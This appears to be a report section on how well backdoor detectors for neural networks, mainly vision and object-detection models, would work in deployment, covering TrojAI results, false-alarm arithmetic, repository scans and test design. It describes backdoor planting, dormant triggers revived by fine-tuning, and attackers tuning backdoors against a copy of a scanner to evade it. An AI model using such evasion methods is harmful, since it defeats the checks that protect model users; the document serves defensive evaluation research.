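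In an object-detection model, a backdoor can affect only one box, so a scanner cannot treat the model's output as one label per image. The best AUCs in TrojAI's two object-detection rounds were 0.96 and 0.93, so detecting backdoors in these models seems feasible, at least for teams with over a hundred labelled models.

The second round was much harder for most teams. In August 2022, Reese and colleagues found 70 detectors from ten teams that met their targets for AUC and cross-entropy. In February 2023, only ten detectors met them, all from Purdue. To study the other teams' difficulties, Reese and colleagues had to relax the targets, which added two detectors from SRI with an average AUC of 0.76 and three from ICSI with an average of 0.72.

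Purdue's detectors were largely unaffected by the dataset and by most properties of the trigger. Weaker detectors were about three times as sensitive to the models' settings overall. SRI's and ICSI's results depended on the background images and the trigger's minimum size, and ICSI's also depended on the trigger's colour and number of sides. Detectors with high average scores may therefore be less sensitive to changes in the models, but one strong team isn't enough to establish this.

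Detection accuracy also varied with the backdoor's effect on the model's output. In August 2022, backdoor detectors correctly classified 67% of the models whose trigger made them mislabel an object and 89% of the rest. The rest included clean models, so part of the gap may arise because the detectors tended to classify models as clean. It would be fairer to compare mislabelling triggers only with triggers that make a bounding box vanish or move.

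Detection accuracy varied little with architecture in either round, but its relationship with model quality went in opposite directions. The usual measure of quality in object detection is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds the right objects in the right places. In August 2022, backdoor detectors correctly classified 87% of the models that scored at least 0.30 on clean images and 79% of the rest. In February 2023, they correctly classified 79% of the models that scored at least 0.66 and 90% of the rest.

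Reese and colleagues suggest that the reversal may have come from using validation images in one round and test images in the other. The thresholds are also so far apart that a model in the better group in 2022 could have been in the worse group in 2023. If detection is easiest for models of middling quality, both results could be true.

The TrojAI teams needed considerable work to adapt a detection method to a new task, even when the underlying idea stayed the same. Reese and colleagues report that methods developed for one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as text. Results for image classifiers therefore can't replace a test on the task that a buyer's model will perform.

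## What benchmark detection rates say about deployment

A benchmark detection rate predicts a scanner's performance in deployment only if the benchmark's models and attacks resemble those the user will encounter. The user also needs to know the scanner's false alarm rate, which can matter more than the detection rate when backdoors are rare.

### What researchers test their defences on

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025 and recorded how the defences in them had been tested. Nearly all the papers appeared at nine leading conferences on AI and security.

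| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Tested on ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Considered an adaptive attacker | About 58% |
| Reported how stealthy the attacks were | 9 of 183 |
| Reported running time | About 5% |
| Published source code | About 80% |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain tiny images in ten classes, so results on them are weak evidence about a model that sorts full-size photographs into a thousand classes. Abad and colleagues say in their conclusion that 73% of defences used only these two datasets. That claim is probably too strong, because by their own count most papers used three datasets.

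Most papers tested detectors on one to five attacks. The BadNets patch and the blended pattern, both from 2017, were the most common, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. A detector can therefore have a high published score without having been tested on a recent attack.

An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the backdoor to evade it. About 67% of the papers at security conferences considered such an attacker, compared with 55% at AI conferences. These figures may overstate how thoroughly the defences were tested, since the people who design a defence usually also design the attack on it and have little incentive to make that attack succeed.

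Most of the papers don't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, although a growing share do. In Abad and colleagues' own experiments, CIFAR-100 models that had not been attacked had an average accuracy of 3.6% with the AIBD defence and 82.4% with BadExpert. A test that used only backdoored models and measured only attack success could rank AIBD higher.

These percentages cover every kind of backdoor defence, including methods that clean the training data, so they don't describe detectors alone. Abad and colleagues also left out journals and smaller conferences.

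Pichler and colleagues make the related complaint that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, with no false positive rates reported. They give no count, and the complaint is too broad for model-level detectors. The HTell, DFBScanner and DECREE papers, for example, all report how many clean models were flagged. But these tests used at most a few hundred clean models, too few to establish the low false positive rate a detector needs when backdoors are rare.

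### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Suppose a company downloads 10,000 models, of which 10 are backdoored. Its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. On average it flags 9 of the backdoored models and about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged models are backdoored.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with a backdoor, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

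$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F} .$$

The same detector would look excellent on a benchmark in which half of the models are backdoored. About 95% of its alarms would be correct, because the benchmark has far fewer clean models for every backdoored one.

For half of the company's alarms to be correct, the detector can wrongly flag only 9 of the 9,990 clean models. Its false positive rate would have to be

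$$F = \frac{\pi T}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.999} \approx 0.09\% .$$

Demonstrating such a low false-alarm rate requires testing many clean models. If a detector's false-alarm rate is $F$, the chance of no false alarms among $n$ independent clean models is $(1-F)^n$. For $F = 0.09\%$, this drops below 5% only when $n$ reaches about 3,300. If the test produces one false alarm, the number needed rises to about 5,300.

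The largest test sets in TrojAI's vision rounds had 288 models, roughly half of them backdoored. A detector that flagged none of the 144 or so clean ones could still have a false positive rate of about 2%, which would mean around 200 false alarms for the company.

The next table applies the published error rates of four detectors to the company's 10,000 models. It assumes that each detector can scan these types of model and works as well on downloaded models as it did in its developers' tests.

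| Detector | Clean models tested | Clean models flagged in the test | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 426 | 2.1% | 211 | 4.5% |
| DFBScanner | 382 | 4.2% | 418 | 2.3% |
| DECREE | 111 | 1.8% | 180 | 5.2% |
| SSL-Cleanse | 600 | 12% | About 1,200 | 0.6% |

The first three detectors found at least 97% of the backdoored models in these tests. Raising their detection rates to 100% would hardly change the values in the last column, while halving their false positive rates would nearly double those values.

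Even a detector with a high AUC can miss many backdoored models at the low false positive rate this user needs, because AUC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 would find about 57% of the backdoored models at a false positive rate of 0.09%. With an AUC of 0.90, close to the best scores for trigger inversion in TrojAI's early rounds, it would find about 10%. Real scores won't follow these distributions exactly, so the percentages are approximate.

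The company could run a second, slower detector on the roughly 509 flagged models. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 8 backdoored and 25 clean models would remain flagged, so about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because a clean model with a natural backdoor could trigger both detectors.

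The share of alarms that are correct also depends heavily on the share of models that are backdoored. If the company had reason to think that one in ten of a supplier's models was backdoored, it could expect two-thirds of the original detector's alarms on that supplier's models to be correct.

### What TrojAI's tests controlled for

TrojAI avoided several weaknesses of tests in which researchers evaluate their own detectors. NIST ran the detectors itself and did not send the test models to the teams. Reese and colleagues explain that sharing the models would have made it easier for people to intervene, perhaps even to solve some cases by hand.

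Teams submitted their software in sealed containers, which also tested whether it could run unattended. Research code often works only when its author is there to fix it. For official results, NIST required each container to be able to inspect a model and to retrain the detector on a new set of models. The aim was to produce software that people could use after the round ended.

This is good evidence that the scores didn't come from manual work on the test models, but weaker evidence about deployment, because each round also supplied training models of the same general kind. A team could learn what the test engineers' backdoors looked like and choose a detection threshold to suit those backdoors. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has no labelled models from that stranger to learn from.

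The attacks in the early rounds were simple, mostly coloured polygons and colour filters. The test engineers later responded to the detectors in a general way, adding textures to the polygons to make them harder to reconstruct. An attacker trying to evade one particular detector can study it much more closely.

NIST also chose which models to include. Its engineers put 19,264 in the programme's datasets and left out another 28,235, either because those models weren't accurate enough or because the rounds didn't need them. Models in a public repository don't have to pass any such check.

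An experiment with language models shows that this kind of selection can affect detection results. One round included only backdoored models with an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger. Reese and colleagues later ran the leading detectors on 12 of the rejected models, whose backdoors worked less reliably. Four detectors had perfect AUCs on the official test set, but their results on the rejected models varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

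In an earlier round, where the models answered questions about a text, a similar change lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. The effect evidently depends on the task or the detectors, and 12 models is a small sample. But an attacker may be satisfied with a trigger that works a third of the time, especially if many people use the model. Tests of detectors for vision models should therefore also include backdoors that work only some of the time.

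### Unknown training data, scanning time and later changes

People who download a model often don't know what data it was trained on. This is a problem for detectors that need reference models trained on the same dataset, or a threshold chosen for each combination of dataset and architecture. Users can choose the nearest available settings, but the experiments on unfamiliar architectures suggest that a detector's published error rates may not apply in that case.

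Scanning time limits which detectors a large repository can use. In one recent study, researchers scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms over six weeks. At the average times measured in HTell's benchmark, one machine would need about half an hour to scan that many models with HTell, nearly two years with MM-BD and 28 years with BARBIE. These figures are only for scale, since many of the models weren't image classifiers, and they exclude the time to download and load each file.

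Nearly all the models in a repository are probably clean, so scan time on clean models matters most. Abad and colleagues found that some defences ran faster on clean models than on backdoored ones, while others ran slower, possibly because they keep searching when they find nothing. Three methods failed to finish some experiments within ten hours. On ImageNet-1K, some runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory.

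A scan result also applies only to the exact file scanned. Reese and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor by fine-tuning it and uploads the result under a similar name. A clean result for the original model doesn't show that the copy is clean. Users can guard against such substitutions by recording a cryptographic hash of the scanned file, a short code computed from its contents, and checking that it matches the hash of the file they run.

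The user may also change the model after the scan, for example by compressing it or training it for a new task. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor in a vision encoder can stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. The user should therefore scan the final model as well as the downloaded one.

### Malicious code and backdoored weights in public repositories

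Reports of "malicious models" in public repositories usually concern program code in the model file, not the backdoors that these detectors look for. Some file formats allow such code to run when someone loads the file, and an attacker can use it to steal data or take control of the computer. A backdoor in the weights needs no such code, because the weights themselves make the model give the wrong answer when the trigger appears.

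The scan of 145,000 models mentioned above comes from *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026). The software loads each model, runs it on an artificial input and records its requests to the operating system. The scan found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, the best-known of the three platforms. One gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It had been online for three days, and people had downloaded it 108 times.

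That method can't find a backdoored classifier, because the model takes an image and returns a label like any other classifier, without causing unusual activity in the operating system. A random test image is also very unlikely to contain the trigger. A format such as SafeTensors, which stores only weights, protects users from hidden code but not from backdoored weights.

Other studies of public repositories also focus on code. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counts a model as malicious if it performs dangerous operations such as opening a network connection or running commands. It also reports that Hugging Face checks uploaded files for unsafe ways of storing models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major platform with built-in scanners. A file that passes such checks may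 still contain a backdoor in its weights.

Scans for malicious code give some idea of how rare sabotage might be. Ali and Case found about one malicious model in 3,500, and they cite an earlier scan that found 91 among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. If backdoored weights were as rare as one in 3,500, the detector in the example would need a false positive rate of about 0.025% for half of its alarms to be correct. Demonstrating that rate would require testing it on nearly 12,000 clean models without a false alarm. But nobody knows whether backdoored weights are as common as malicious code, and the scans counted only the malicious code they could detect.

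False alarms have already been a problem for code scanners. Ali and Case describe an earlier study in which researchers watched for suspicious requests to the operating system while models loaded, and 84% of the models they flagged were harmless. A person can settle such cases by looking at what the code does, but someone checking an alarm about a model's weights may find a working trigger and still not know whether anyone planted it.

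A search of research preprints found no confirmed case of a backdoor in the weights of a deployed vision model. Such a search would miss cases reported only in the news, and a company that found a backdoor might not disclose it. An undiscovered backdoor would leave no record. The absence of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that backdoors are rare.

Reese and colleagues describe several incidents at AI companies, but most involve the alleged theft of trade secrets. The closest to a backdoor is a report that a ByteDance intern sabotaged a model's training by altering code, and they note that little information is available. Their own experiments show that people can plant backdoors in many kinds of model, but not how often anyone does so outside a laboratory.

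### Whether an imperfect scanner is still worth using

A scanner can make attacks harder even if it misses some. An attacker who copies a published method may not know how to avoid detection, and a scanner that finds the standard attacks would stop them. A more skilled attacker would have to spend time on evasion and might end up with a trigger that works less often.

How much detection hinders an attacker depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If a repository detects 90% of backdoored uploads, an attacker needs ten attempts on average to get one through. That may be a serious obstacle if each attempt exposes the attacker's identity, but not if accounts are free and the attacker can train another model overnight.

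An attacker who has a copy of the scanner can test each version of a backdoored model in private and upload only one that passes. Ali and Case assume that attackers who hide code in model files do this with existing scanners. The scanner's detection rate on the models such an attacker uploads could be close to zero, even if its detection rate on a benchmark is high.

False alarms do more harm in some situations than in others. A buyer choosing among several equally good models can reject any that the scanner flags. With a false positive rate of 5%, the buyer gives up one clean model in twenty, which may be a small loss, so the scanner could be worth using. In the earlier example, a repository that deleted every flagged model would remove about 500 honest uploads to stop 9 backdoored ones, which could make the same scanner unacceptable.

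The argument about costs supports running a scanner, but not treating a model as safe because it passed. In the example, passing the scan lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. If attackers knew how to evade the scanner and it caught only 20% of their models, the probability would fall only to about 1 in 1,200. Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including checks on where the model and its data came from, filters on its inputs and monitoring while it is in use.

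### A test that would support a deployment claim

A developer who claims that a detector is ready for use should test it on attacks and architectures that played no part in its design. Holding out random models isn't enough, because the detector will have learned from other models with the same trigger or architecture. An independent team could choose the held-out attacks and keep them secret. NIST kept its test models secret but supplied training models made in the same way, which this team would not do.

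The selection should cover different kinds of attack, because twenty variations on a small patch add less information than one patch, one warp, one semantic trigger and one backdoor with correctly labelled poisoned images. Abad and colleagues recommend including easy attacks as well as hard ones, since a defence that handles the hard ones may still fail on an easy one. In their tests on CIFAR-100, the simple BadNets patch still had a success rate of 93.8% against a defence called Compatibility Clustering.

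The developer should also report the detection rate for each kind of attack separately. If nine-tenths of the test models have patch backdoors and the rest have semantic ones, a detector that finds all of the first kind and none of the second has an overall rate of 90%, which would be useless to someone worried about semantic triggers.

Most of the test models should be clean. The 3,300 needed in the earlier example should vary as much as the models that users download, including mediocre and unusually trained ones. If the developer made them all by fine-tuning the same network, the detector would tend to make the same mistakes on them, and the test would be less informative than one with 3,300 varied models.

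Training thousands of models takes a lot of compute. A developer can use less by running the detector on models from a public repository, and can estimate its false positive rate without knowing which of them are clean. If the detector flags 5% of a large random sample, and fewer than one in a thousand of those models is backdoored, nearly all of the alarms must be false, so the false positive rate is close to 5%. This works as long as the false positive rate is well above the share of backdoored models, which is almost certainly true of the detectors in the table.

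The test should cover adaptive attackers separately. Pichler and colleagues argue that the attacker should have the advantage, since the attacker can respond to a published defence, while the defender can't change it after seeing the attack. The developer should therefore give the finished detector to other researchers to try to defeat, then report how many of their backdoored models it finds. Those researchers should have realistic time and computing power, and their backdoors should still work reliably and leave the model accurate on ordinary images.

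The developer has to fix the detector's threshold and settings before the test begins. If the detector needs a different threshold for each architecture, the software should include the rule for choosing it, so that a user can apply it to an unfamiliar model. Abad and colleagues also recommend repeating each experiment and reporting the variation, because some methods give different answers from one run to the next. The results should also include models that the detector can't process, because a scanner that crashes on a tenth of downloaded models gives the user no answer for those.

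The developer should also report how much computing time and memory the scanner needs, with separate figures for clean and backdoored models, and include the training of any reference models the user has to supply. The total time should include checking alarms. If a specialist needed one hour for each of the 509 flagged models in the example, the work would take about 13 weeks, and the company would still have one backdoored model that the scanner had missed.
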